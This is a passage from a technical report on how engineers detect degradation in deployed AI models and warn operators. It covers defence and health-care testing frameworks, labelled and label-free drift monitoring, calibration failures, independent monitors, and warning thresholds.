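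Smith proposes usability testing to check whether people understand how a system works and whether the system complies with the framework. To cover degradation, the test would have to include a degraded version of the system, because someone who understands every screen when the model is working well may still overlook a message that appears only when it degrades.

### The National Academies report

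The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* treats degradation as a matter of organisation as well as design. It says users should be able to see the limits of an AI system's competence. It also calls for processes that track drift and software changes, a repository where users and supervisors record odd behaviour, and a map of which later tasks would suffer if the system degraded or failed. An organisation can use this map to work out whom to warn. For example, if a model that reads satellite images feeds a program that plans supply routes, the route planners need to know when the image model gets worse, even though they never use it themselves.

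The committee found that the Defense Department had no system for periodically checking its AI for drift, or for telling operators how well an AI system applied to the problem they were working on. It recommended that the Air Force create an AI maintenance workforce, like the one it has for aircraft, to keep the data current, assess the models, and set thresholds for retraining.

The National Academies committee distinguished information on the operator's display about what the system is doing now from explanations of what it has done. It reviewed evidence that both help, including a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people decided whether to accept a software agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to a basic display raised correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty too raised correct acceptance by another 2% and correct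 rejection by another 14%. Uncertainty information therefore helped mainly by leading people to refuse bad advice, and a degradation signal needs to do the same. However, the experiment dealt with uncertainty about single recommendations, which is different from conveying a lasting decline in performance.

Researchers disagree about when operators should get such information. Some argue for live displays, because what people were taught about a system that learns will soon be out of date. Others think people in demanding military work are too busy to evaluate an AI system while using it, so they must get the information in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. The committee left the question to research. At least some information about degradation has to come during use, because a briefing can cover a known limit, such as poor performance over water, but not a camera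 that fails an hour later.

### How the frameworks compare

*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), a framework for managing trust while people and AI work together, includes monitoring among the team's activities. Team members track each other's performance, including the AI system's, and communicate their current status. In *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts agreed that a test plan should state how all relevant stakeholders will learn about a system's performance.

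| Framework | What people should learn | Who should learn it | When | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDermott and colleagues | Reliability in each context, failures, changes in behaviour, mismatch with the task | The operator | Continuously for reliability; early enough to intervene for failures | Users rate each theme high, medium or low |
| Smith | Limits, unfamiliar scenarios, "issues", shutdowns | Users, and others whom the team names in its plans | No time limit | Usability tests and a checklist |
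| National Academies | Limits of competence, drift, effects on later tasks | Operators and maintenance staff | Open to dispute: live, or before and after the work | Periodic audits and incident records |
| *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* | Current status and each member's performance | The whole team | During the work | Tracking of trust over time |

None of the entries contains a number. No single number would fit every case, since a driver may need a warning within seconds and a radiology department within weeks, so MITRE expects engineers to adapt the requirements. But the adaptation procedure doesn't supply numbers either. The handbook's finished examples for the telescope and the planning tool include no time limit, error rate or pass mark, so an engineer could follow the whole procedure and still write a requirement that no system could be shown to have failed.

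### What the Defense Department tests

The Defense Department can insist on numbers because it tests systems before it fields them. In April 2024 it issued non-binding guidance on testing human-systems integration, the practice of designing a system around the people who will operate and maintain it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December, has more force because it implements policy, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational tests, the intended users operate a system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests, made while developers can still change the design, and includes testing of calibrated trust and human-machine teaming.

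The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, and that the department's measures of teaming are neither comprehensive nor mature. It also notes that when a system takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. If so, a vague requirement for warnings is as much a problem for the tester as for the operator.

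Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testers have concentrated on the machine's performance and reliability and neglected how it fits in with its operators, which may affect how well it performs. In aviation, by contrast, test pilots' rating scales measure the pilot and the aircraft together, so the ratings depend on the pilot's skill and alertness (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). A good pilot who has been compensating for an AI that has begun to fail could therefore still rate the workload as comfortable. The same article says that nobody has yet developed a scale for testing aircraft with AI, and that the rules and guidance lack standard terms for such testing.

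A test of degradation signals therefore needs to measure both whether the machine gave its warning and whether the people did something useful in response. The National Academies report describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. A warning that works in the developer's tests could also fail in actual use.

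### Overcommunicating and false alarms

Smith's advice to overcommunicate seems to conflict with MITRE's requirement to minimise false alarms. Neither works if taken literally, because a system could follow Smith's advice by warning constantly and meet MITRE's requirement by never warning.

Smith's advice conflicts less with MITRE's when read in context. Smith's slide lists it under fairness, next to advice about disclosing limitations and deliberate bias. It can be read as a call to share facts generously, for people to consult when they choose. A page listing forty known weaknesses takes none of an operator's attention until she opens it, whereas forty alarms in a shift interrupt her forty times. A team can follow Smith when writing the page and MITRE when designing the alarms, as long as it doesn't rely on the page for warnings the operator needs at once.

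MITRE's own list contains a harder conflict. The automation must clearly direct attention to its failures, but it must also determine whether the operator can be interrupted. In the handbook's example, an automated assistant alerts the operator immediately when someone misses a critical step in a life-critical procedure, but holds back new sensor information for two minutes until the procedure is over. If the new information is that a sensor has failed, two minutes is far too long to wait when the procedure depends on that sensor, but acceptable when it doesn't. The urgency therefore depends on whether the operator is currently relying on the degraded function, and a designer can't build in that rule without first recording which functions each procedure uses.

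### A requirement that a system can fail

MITRE's requirement to direct attention to failures, malfunctions and changes in behaviour leaves open which changes count, how soon the notice must come, and how to tell whether it drew anyone's attention. A drone that searches for survivors with an infrared camera shows how an engineer could settle these questions. If the camera freezes on an old image, the classifier keeps examining the same empty hillside and reporting that nobody is there.

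The time limit can come from the task. Once the operator learns of the fault, the drone has to go back over the ground it has missed and then return to where it was, which takes about twice as long as the fault lasted. If the battery allows four extra minutes, the fault can last two. That might leave 90 seconds for the system to give its warning and 30 for the operator to act on it. The requirement could then read:

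> If the infrared image stops updating during a search, the system shall within 90 seconds show a warning on the main display that names the camera and the time the fault began. The warning shall stay until the operator acknowledges it. To test this requirement, testers freeze the image 46 times without telling the operators in advance when. A trial succeeds if the warning appears within 90 seconds and the operator switches to the spare camera within a further 30 seconds. The system passes if at most one trial fails and it gives at most one false warning in 48 hours of fault-free searching.

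The numbers are illustrative, but they make a weak system unlikely to pass. A system that succeeds on only 90% of faults has a probability of 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 4.8%, of passing the first part. A system that averages one false warning every ten hours has about the same chance of passing the second part. Even a system that succeeds on 98% of faults would fail the first part almost one time in four, so a supplier would want to do better than that or pay for more trials with a looser limit.

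This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. Forty-six faults shown to one operator would not be independent, because after the first few she would be expecting more. The testers need many operators, with the faults spread thinly among ordinary searches.

If typical operators don't act on a warning in time, it has not directed their attention, and the product should fail the test. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* would have passed a test of the machine alone because it did give a warning, though only for one second and in another room. A supplier might object to failing because an operator was slow, and it can fairly insist that the operators in the test have had the normal training and have no more to do than they would on a real search.

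The test still has two weaknesses. It covers only the fault that the engineers thought of, and the Defense Department's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems warns that opaque AI components perform unpredictably in scenarios nobody has tested. It also depends on a fault with a clear beginning. When a model trained on summer landscapes begins to struggle with autumn, there is no clear moment to start timing. For slow degradation, the requirement would have to limit the number of cases or errors before the warning, instead of the time.

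### Does "teammate" mislead?

All these frameworks borrow to some degree from human teams, and critics think the comparison does harm. A stronger objection than the Geneva paper's point about solidarity concerns what people expect of a teammate. A tired colleague usually knows he is tired and may say so, and even if he doesn't, his voice and manner show it. A classifier gives no such signs, and someone who thinks of it as a teammate may take their absence to mean that it is working well.

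Some of the evidence that the National Academies committee collected supports this worry. On Lee and See's account of trust, people can come to trust a system that behaves and talks "like a pilot" as they would a pilot, whatever its explanations contain. In some studies, explanations increased the risk of overreliance even when they contained no meaningful new information. A system that acts like a colleague could therefore raise trust just when a degradation signal should lower it. Comparing the system to a teammate can also blur responsibility, because a program can't answer for a mistake as a human teammate can.

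Defenders of human-machine teaming value the idea because it makes designers study the user as well as the machine, which a designer who thinks only of a tool may forget to do. *Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes teaming as a relationship in which the person, the machine and their interactions all shape trust. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, treats the AI as a "team member with agency". It draws on decades of work linking the performance of human teams to their members' shared understanding, including knowledge of what each member is good at. On this view, a degradation signal is an ordinary part of teamwork because it corrects what the other members believe the AI can do.

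Nor does the comparison have to make the machine an equal. The National Academies committee titled a chapter "Trusting AI Teammates", but MITRE's authors, who write of automated "partners", require designers to keep the automation subordinate to the operator at all times. (They are not quite consistent, since they also advise designers to consider giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions.)

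The requirements about degradation lose very little if "teammate" is replaced with "equipment". Equipment can also show how reliable it is in each context, draw attention to its failures, and leave time for a person to take over. A designer can therefore accept all the duties that the defenders care about without giving the machine a name or a friendly voice, or making it apologize. The critics have a stronger case against those features than against the requirements.

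The comparison with people could mislead engineers about one requirement. MITRE's list includes a rule that automation shall have "an awareness of its capabilities" relative to the task. People often have this awareness, but a model given an unfamiliar kind of image may not. The National Academies committee called for ways to show operators that a system is near its limits even when the system can't recognise them. An engineer who took MITRE's rule literally might rely on the failing model to report its own failure. A separate monitor that checks the model's inputs and outputs against something independent of the model could satisfy the rule even if the model can't recognise its own limits.

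## How engineers detect degradation and carry the signal

A monitor separate from the model needs something to compare the model's answers with. It can use the right answers, earlier inputs, the model's own confidence, a fixed set of test questions, or a second system's answers. Each comparison reveals some faults early and others late, and misses some entirely. Engineers also have to build a channel from the monitor to the person. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* detected its own fault at once, but the news never reached the officers on the bridge.

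### Counting errors

The most direct way to detect degradation is to find the right answers for a sample of recent cases and count how many the model got wrong. Engineers call a case with its right answer attached a labelled case. Distinguishing a real drop in accuracy from chance takes a surprising number of labelled cases.

Suppose a model normally gets 95% of cases right, and a hospital wants to know whether it has fallen to 90%. A standard formula gives the approximate number of labelled cases:

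*n* = [(*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is 0.95 and *p*₁ is 0.90. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is (0.611 / 0.05)², or about 150 cases. If staff label 10 cases a day, they need 15 days. A model that handles 500 cases a day will make about 375 extra errors in that time.

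The 150 is approximate because errors come in whole numbers. An alarm at 12 errors in 150 cases would catch the fall 83% of the time, with a 7% chance of a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 13 errors would lower those figures to 75% and 4%. The size of the fall matters much more than the choice of threshold. A fall to 85% takes about 43 cases to detect, or less than a week of labelling, while a fall to 93% takes about 820, or nearly three months.

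The right answers may also arrive late. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give two examples: a bank may confirm fraud only when a customer disputes a charge, and a loan default happens months after the lending decision. If every right answer took a month to arrive, the hospital would need 45 days instead of 15 to detect the fall. Detection takes even longer for small groups of patients. In a random sample of ten cases a day, a group that makes up 5% of cases gets an average of one label every two days, so the same fall within that group would take 300 days to detect. The hospital can shorten this by labelling more cases from the group.

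With enough labels, a test picks up declines in performance that are too small to matter. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, a retrospective study, found strong evidence that every model it tested got worse between January 2017 and March 2019. When the researchers projected the trends to 2030, the loss of benefit to patients was clinically insignificant for the best model, which combined many decision trees, but clinically significant for a neural network. Unless a hospital decided in advance how much decline to tolerate, it would raise the same alarm for both models.

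### Making a few labels go further

A second model can supply provisional answers for the unlabelled cases. These will contain mistakes, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* corrects for them with the few labelled cases. In its simplest form the estimate is

error rate = *u* + (*t* − *s*)

where *u* is the model's error rate on the unlabelled cases as judged by the second model, *s* is the same judgement on the labelled cases, and *t* is the true error rate on those labelled cases. Suppose the second model counts 8% of the unlabelled answers as wrong. On the labelled cases it counts 9% as wrong, but the truth is 11%. It has missed two points' worth of errors, so the corrected estimate is 10%.

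The researchers tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions. At each step they had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 they added questions that the model could not answer, and its average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using the labelled cases alone. A more accurate second model brought the alarm forward to about step 450. In an image task where they gradually added noise, the error passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm.

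The gain is modest, and the delays are long even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Part of the delay arises because they monitored the average error since the beginning. If a model has a 5% error rate over its first 1,000 cases and a 15% rate after that, its average since the beginning will not reach 10% until it has handled another 1,000 cases. A monitor for an operator would do better to track the error over a recent window, although that estimate would be noisier because it uses fewer cases.

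### Comparing the inputs

Inputs are available immediately and need no labels, so a monitor can compare this week's with last year's. Guan and colleagues describe several ways of doing this in hospitals. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of a single quantity, such as age. If 30% of last year's patients were under 50 and 48% of this week's are, the gap at age 50 is 0.18. With 200 patients in each sample, a gap above about 0.14 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but with 100,000 in each, a gap of about 0.006 is enough. A busy service will therefore get alarms about changes too small to matter.

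A large gap need not mean worse results either, as the example of the camera that failed at dusk showed. Leest and colleagues add that two different events can produce the same change in the inputs. Their example is a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. Recorded listening may drop because customers are listening less, and these customers are more likely to cancel. It may also drop because the software has failed to match customers with their listening records and has filled in zeros. These customers are no more likely to cancel than before, so the model's predictions about them are wrong.

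Leest and colleagues tested two established methods for estimating performance without new labels. Reweighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which makes sense if the customers have changed. If only the records have changed, it makes sense to use matching, which pairs each new case with old ones and uses their labels. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations the model finds with the share of its predicted cancellations that are right.

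| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the change it assumes and badly for the other. When both changes occur together, using either method gives worse results than assuming that nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues instead record faults inside the data pipeline, such as failed matches and out-of-date tables, and reproduce them on old labelled data together with the change in customers. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, which used real datasets with simulated faults. The approach works only if engineers are already monitoring the part of the pipeline that breaks.

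### Why a model is a poor judge of itself

Many models attach a confidence to each answer. Confidence is calibrated if 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The average confidence of a calibrated model equals its accuracy, so a monitor could use that average to estimate accuracy without waiting for labels.

Engineers measure calibration on past data, and it may not hold when conditions change. A model computes its answer and its confidence from the same input with the same learned weights, so a fault that spoils one can spoil the other. If rain hides the edge of a vehicle, a classifier may confidently report an empty road because the image now resembles the empty roads in its training data. Its accuracy might fall to 70% while its average confidence stays at 93%. Checking whether confidence is still calibrated requires labelled cases, so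 a hospital that relies on confidence because it has no labels can't check.

For *A global log for medical AI* (2025), since revised with data from later deployments, researchers recorded every prediction of several models in hospital use. One of them, BEACON, predicts organ failure in intensive care, partly from blood tests for lactate, which rises when circulation is poor. The researchers looked at predictions from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. The average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest lactate test aged over the course of a day. A score of 0.01 amounts to 99% confidence that nothing is wrong. Clinicians could take a falling score as a sign of improvement when it reflected old data.

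An earlier evaluation found little of this effect, but it left out the moments when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which was when the data were old.

A model's confidence can also go wrong while it still ranks cases well, as in the kidney-injury study. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 through a simulated deployment from 2018 to 2023. The model still ranked patients well by their chance of admission, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.860 in training. But the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 understates the error to expect on new patients, because the model had learned from the patients it was measured on, but an error of seven beds a day is still large enough for a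 bed manager to notice.

### Test questions and second opinions

Fixed test questions avoid the wait for labels because staff know the answers in advance. Every night the monitor sends the model the same 200 cases and compares the results with the previous night's. Reusing the same cases makes the test more sensitive than drawing a fresh sample each night. Suppose an update turns 12 right answers into wrong ones and 2 wrong answers into right ones, and the score drops from 190 to 180. If the model were no worse, a split as lopsided as 12 to 2 would happen less than 1% of the time.

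*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares monitoring health AI to routine quality control for imaging equipment, and the comparison fits test questions well. A hospital can check the scanner and the model together by scanning a test object with known properties. If it only feeds stored images to the model, it won't notice a cracked detector. Stored questions also become outdated and can't show that a new disease has arrived or that doctors have redefined an old one.

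A second system can check the model on live cases. Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions, each with 95% accuracy, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 9.5% of cases. If one falls to 85%, they will disagree on 18.5%. At 500 cases a day, disagreements rise from about 48 to about 93, which is obvious within a day. The count doesn't show which system has got worse, and it may not change if the same fault affects both.

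Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a version that needs less computation and only one model. They replace the model's last layer with a range of plausible alternatives and record the highest rate at which any alternative disagrees with the model's usual answers. They first do this many times on familiar data to learn how much disagreement is normal. Once the model is in use, the monitor raises an alarm if the disagreement on a batch of new cases is higher than in 90% of those trials.

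With images of lymph-node tissue from an unfamiliar hospital, this method detected the loss of performance 89% of the time from ten images and 99% of the time from fifty. With heart-disease records from fifty patients, it detected the loss only 69% of the time on average, and the rate varied by 33 points (one standard deviation) across ten runs. The researchers also tried it on a model that predicts death within 14 days of admission. It raised few alarms over the years in which the model kept performing well, and it raised them when the researchers introduced patients from age groups on which the model performed badly. Ten or fifty unlabelled cases compare well with 150 labelled ones. However, the alternatives share most of the model, so a fault in the shared part could lead them all to agree on a wrong answer.

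| Method | What it can detect | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | Any large enough fall in accuracy on the cases sampled | 15 days in the example, plus the wait for right answers | Falls in small groups |
| Input tests | New equipment, new kinds of case, broken data feeds | Hours or days | Faults in the model; new right answers for old inputs |
| Model's confidence | More cases that the model treats as doubtful | At once | Confident errors |
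| Fixed test questions | Changes to the model or its software | The next scheduled run | Changes in live cases |
| Second system | Errors that the two systems do not share | Hours or days | Shared errors; which system is at fault |

The methods work best together. Guan and colleagues describe a scheme where a drift alarm prompts experts to label more cases. If the hospital in the example raised its labelling from 10 cases a day to 50 after such an alarm, it could confirm or dismiss a fall to 90% in 3 days instead of 15. Checking the alarm this way also spares the operator a warning every time the inputs change harmlessly.

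### What hospitals found in use

Few of these methods have documented results outside the laboratory. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, only nine evaluated it on a live system, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

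*A global log for medical AI* describes one of the clearer cases of a model that got worse in use. From May to December 2025, the Mount Sinai Health System in New York logged 2.9 million predictions from a model, made by the software company Epic, that estimates which patients will miss their appointments. On ordinary days the model scored 0.646, meaning that if one patient missed an appointment and another kept theirs, it gave the first a higher risk about 65% of the time. During heat waves, storms and floods, more patients stayed away and the score fell by up to 0.084, which the paper reports as a 13% decline. A coin flip would score 0.5, so at worst the model lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

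The researchers found the drop in performance afterwards, by matching the logs to US National Weather Service records. The hospital had the labels, since it knows by the end of each day who has turned up, but someone had to think of separating the stormy days from the rest. Now that the pattern is known, the weather forecast could trigger a warning the day before, which no test of accuracy could do.

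The same logs showed a fault that may have been there from the start. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. These appointments were often for different services and made up only 0.07% of the total, so the error would not show up in an overall accuracy figure.

At Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, an input alarm came months after the change that caused it. Clalit used a model with 48 inputs to decide which chronic patients its nurses should contact first. In March 2023 its laboratories switched to a new test kit for the enzyme LDH. The monitor detected a change in the LDH values in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit. The model used each patient's most recent result, so the new values entered the data only as patients came back for tests. The alarm did not show whether the predictions had got worse. A note from the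 laboratory in March would have given the warning months earlier, and an organisation can require such notes from anyone who changes equipment that feeds a model.

### A monitor with its own faults

A warning starts with the monitor, which should not fail for the same reasons as the system it checks. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a fault that disables both. One such fault silenced the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm. To avoid what they call "common source failure", McDermott and colleagues require automation to have several ways of recognising an unexpected situation.

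Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the faults that leave it working, but one fault in five also disables the monitor. It then catches only 76% of all faults. Raising its detection rate to 99% would increase the total to 79%, while reducing the faults that disable it to one in twenty would instead increase the total to 90%. Time spent separating the monitor from the system it checks is therefore often more useful than time spent improving the test. Engineers can give the monitor a different sensor, a different power supply and computer, or a second model trained on other data.

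Fully separating the monitor from the system it checks is rarely practical. A small drone may have room for only one camera, so its monitor has to use the same images as the classifier. The monitor can still compare those images with independent data, such as the drone's movement. If the drone has flown 200 metres and the image hasn't changed, the camera has frozen, regardless of the classifier's output.

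### Four states

The monitor then has to turn its measurements into a state that people and other programs can act on. Four states are enough for most systems. The numbers below are for a model that is normally 95% accurate.

| State | Meaning | How the system enters it | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Performance is close to the baseline | Recent estimate above 93% | Works as usual |
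| Degraded | The system runs, but worse than the baseline | Recent estimate below 90%, or a confirmed fault in one part | Uses what still works and checks the rest |
| Failed | The system gives no usable output | No output, or accuracy below that of the fallback | Changes to the fallback |
| Unknown | The monitor can't tell | Missing signals, or inputs too old to judge | Cross-checks the output and calls support |

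Designers are most likely to leave out the "unknown" state, because a monitor with no evidence of a fault can easily go on reporting "normal". When the intensive-care model's latest lactate result is a day old, for example, the system should report the risk as unknown, because 0.01 would be misleading. But if the monitor required fresh labels, a system that waits weeks for them would be "unknown" much of the time, and people would soon ignore the word. The monitor should therefore enter this state when its quickest checks are overdue, and report the age of the slower ones separately.

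The table leaves a gap between 90% and 93% on purpose. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green above 50% and red below it, so that tiny fluctuations around 50% make it flip back and forth. The usual cure is hysteresis, which means using one level to enter a state and another to leave it. Suppose the model's estimated accuracy over six days is 91%, 89%, 91%, 89%, 92% and 94%. With a single limit at 90%, the state changes four times. With the two levels in the table, it becomes "degraded" on the second day and returns to "normal" on the sixth. The price is that people may treat the system as degraded for a few days after it has recovered. (How to choose the levels themselves is a question of false alarms and misses, which the next section takes up.)

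Hysteresis does not prevent an alarm when a brief spike crosses the entry level. In February 2026, a monitor of BEACON recorded a difference in accuracy between male and female patients above its warning limit. The difference then shrank, and the researchers attributed the spike to the small number of patients in each 18-day period. Requiring a minimum number of cases per period would have prevented some alarms of this kind but delayed alarms for small groups.

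### When silence means nothing

A regular "alive" message is the remedy for a warning system that can fail silently, as FirstEnergy's did. The monitor might send one every ten seconds, while the operator's display keeps its own timer and changes to "unknown" if 30 seconds pass without one. The timer has to be in the display because a crashed monitor can't send a warning.

The message must also depend on the work it reports on. While FirstEnergy's alarm software was stuck in its loop, a separate program that only reported that the computer was on could have kept reporting that. Engineers can avoid this by having the monitor send the message only after completing a check. Each message should include a number that goes up by one each time and the time of the latest data examined. The display should show that time too, since a frozen screen could otherwise show "normal" for hours without anyone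 noticing.

Staff can test whether the monitor would detect a fault by feeding it one on purpose, such as a set of blurred images once a week, and checking whether the warning reaches the right screen.

### What the message should contain

A state alone gives the operator too little to act on. The message needs to cover what is affected, how badly, since when, the likely cause, and what still works. An invented message from a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might read:

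| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| State | Degraded (previously normal) |
| Affected | Collapsed-lung findings on images from portable scanner P2 |
| How badly | Misses about 1 in 5, normally 1 in 20. Based on 60 confirmed cases; the true figure is probably between 1 in 8 and 1 in 3 |
| Since | Tuesday 3 March, 06:00. Detected Monday 9 March, 14:20 |
| Likely cause | Scanner software update on 3 March (not confirmed) |
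| Still works | All findings from the other scanners |

The two times in the "since" entry serve different purposes. The earlier one identifies the patients whose images someone should read again. In the Clalit case, the message would have had to name March, when the kit changed, rather than mid-year, when the monitor reported it. If the monitor can't date the start, it should give the last time it had good evidence that the system was normal.

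The cause is often the least certain entry. As the streaming example showed, a change in customers and a failure in the records can look the same from outside, so engineers may repair the wrong thing if the message states a cause as fact. Even an uncertain cause helps the operator because it suggests where the problem might spread. If the update caused the problem, the other portable scanners will have it too as soon as they receive the update.

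The "still works" entry keeps people from abandoning the whole system, but it needs its own evidence. It should list other scanners only if the monitor has checked them, not merely because nobody has complained. Screen designers should decide how much of this a busy person sees at once, and in what form.

### Delivery, receipt and record

The message has to reach whoever is relying on the affected function at that moment, who may not be the system's owner. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* assigns the tracking of drift and stability to a product's developers, and safety within the hospital's workflow to the hospital. The developers may therefore be the first to detect a problem but not know which nurse is on duty. The hospital needs a table that links each function to a role and a current shift, and someone has to keep it up to date.

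A warning can appear on a display without anyone noticing it, so the display should prompt the operator to acknowledge it. If no acknowledgement comes within a set time, the system should send the warning to a second person. An acknowledgement shows only that someone pressed a button, so for serious faults the system should also check that someone has acted, for example by switching to a spare camera.

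A log should record when the fault occurred, when it was detected, when the message was sent and displayed, and when someone acknowledged it and acted. *A global log for medical AI* describes a deployment in Vietnam in which a model monitored 15 patients for worsening tetanus and the log recorded whether clinicians handled or ignored each alert. They were more likely to ignore alerts about the most severely ill patients. The researchers suggest that the staff may have been tired of alerts, unsure what they meant, or already aware of the patient's condition. Nobody can tell from the log which explanation is right, but without it nobody would have noticed the pattern. The paper also advises that logging should never delay an alert.

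Naveed and colleagues found that detecting degradation and sending alerts are mostly automated, while setting up the monitor and investigating the problems it detects still take a good deal of human work. They found no source that described monitoring a complete system, from incoming data to the effect on users.

### Losing the link gracefully

A good channel gives people time to respond, and they have more time if the system degrades gracefully. McDermott and colleagues illustrate graceful degradation with the communication link between an operator and an autonomous vehicle. The system alerts the operator to early signs that the link is failing, then shows the vehicle's projected position and an estimate of when the link will return.

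Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres a second towards a ridge that will block its signal for four minutes. If the link drops without warning, the operator knows only that the drone is within 3.6 kilometres of its last position. With 30 seconds' notice, she can confirm its route, tell the ground team that there will be no pictures until 14:06, and decide whether the flight is worth losing contact. While the signal is blocked, her own computer has to estimate the drone's position from the planned route, because the drone can't send anything. This works only if the drone keeps to the plan that both sides had before the signal was lost.

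McDermott and colleagues also want a system to announce that a lost link is about to return, so that the operator can get ready to step in. They give the example of a system that instead reboots when it regains contact, just when the operator wants to use it. They require the automation to keep itself safe when the operator is absent or its information is wrong. For the drone, that could mean circling at a safe height if the link has not come back by 14:10.

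The same principle applies to a system that loses accuracy instead of contact. If an X-ray program becomes unreliable on one scanner, it can stop marking that scanner's images as normal and pass them to a radiologist, while it continues to process images from the other scanners. If the trouble spreads, the hospital can go back to last month's version, and after that to having radiologists read every image themselves. Each step needs a fallback that staff have practised recently.

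### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance handles cases where no person can respond in time. It pairs a complex component, which normally does the work, with a simple one that engineers trust because they can check it thoroughly. A switch monitors where the system is heading and leaves the complex component in control until the last moment when the simple one could still bring the system to safety. The simple component then takes over.

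McDermott and colleagues describe a ground-collision system for aircraft, Auto-GCAS, that works on this principle, although it guards against the pilot's errors as well as the machine's. It pulls the aircraft up at the last moment before a crash becomes unavoidable. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as that moment approaches and touch when the manoeuvre begins, so the pilot can see how soon the automation will intervene.

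For a delivery robot that a learned model steers towards a ledge, the trusted component could be a brake. The distance at which it must take over is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the time the brake takes to respond, and *a* is how quickly it slows the robot. At 2 metres a second, with a response time of half a second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, *d* is 3 metres. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration, it is 5 metres. A switch set to 3 metres would then send the robot over the ledge, so the trusted component is only as good as the conditions its designers assumed. A margin helps, but it also makes the brake cut in more often when nothing is wrong.

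Run-time assurance protects against dangerous actions but not wrong answers. A search drone can avoid every tree while its classifier misses every survivor. Many systems also have no safe action they can take automatically, as a car can by braking. When an X-ray program's result is uncertain, the only safe option is to pass the image to a person, which brings back the problems of time, attention and practice.

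The arrangement can also hide degradation. If the model that steers the robot gets worse, the brake will catch more of its mistakes, the deliveries will still arrive, and the dispatcher may notice only that they are a little late. Engineers can detect this without labels by counting how often the brake takes over. If it used to cut in twice a week and now does so twice a day, the monitor should report the robot as degraded, even though the robot has not hit anything.

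## When to warn: thresholds, false alarms and lead time

A monitor can seldom prove that a system has degraded, but an engineer can use its evidence to estimate the probability of degradation. Someone then has to choose the probability at which to warn the operator. Setting this threshold too low causes false alarms, while setting it too high delays or prevents warnings of real degradation.

A warning about a degraded system is a hit, and failing to warn about one is a miss. A warning about a healthy system is a false alarm. Changing the warning threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better monitor or more data.

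### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence so far, that the system is degraded. An operator who switches to the fallback when the system was healthy loses *F*, the cost of a false alarm. One who stays with the system when it was degraded loses *M*, the cost of a miss. On average, switching costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and staying costs *p* × *M*. Switching is therefore the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or

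*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Take the image-sorting aid that is 95% accurate when healthy and 70% when degraded, beside a user who scores 80% alone. Over 100 cases, leaving a healthy aid costs her 15 extra errors and following a degraded one costs her 10. The threshold is 15/25, so she should switch only if the aid is more than 60% likely to be degraded. (The earlier figure of 63% was slightly higher because the true warning there came five cases late.)

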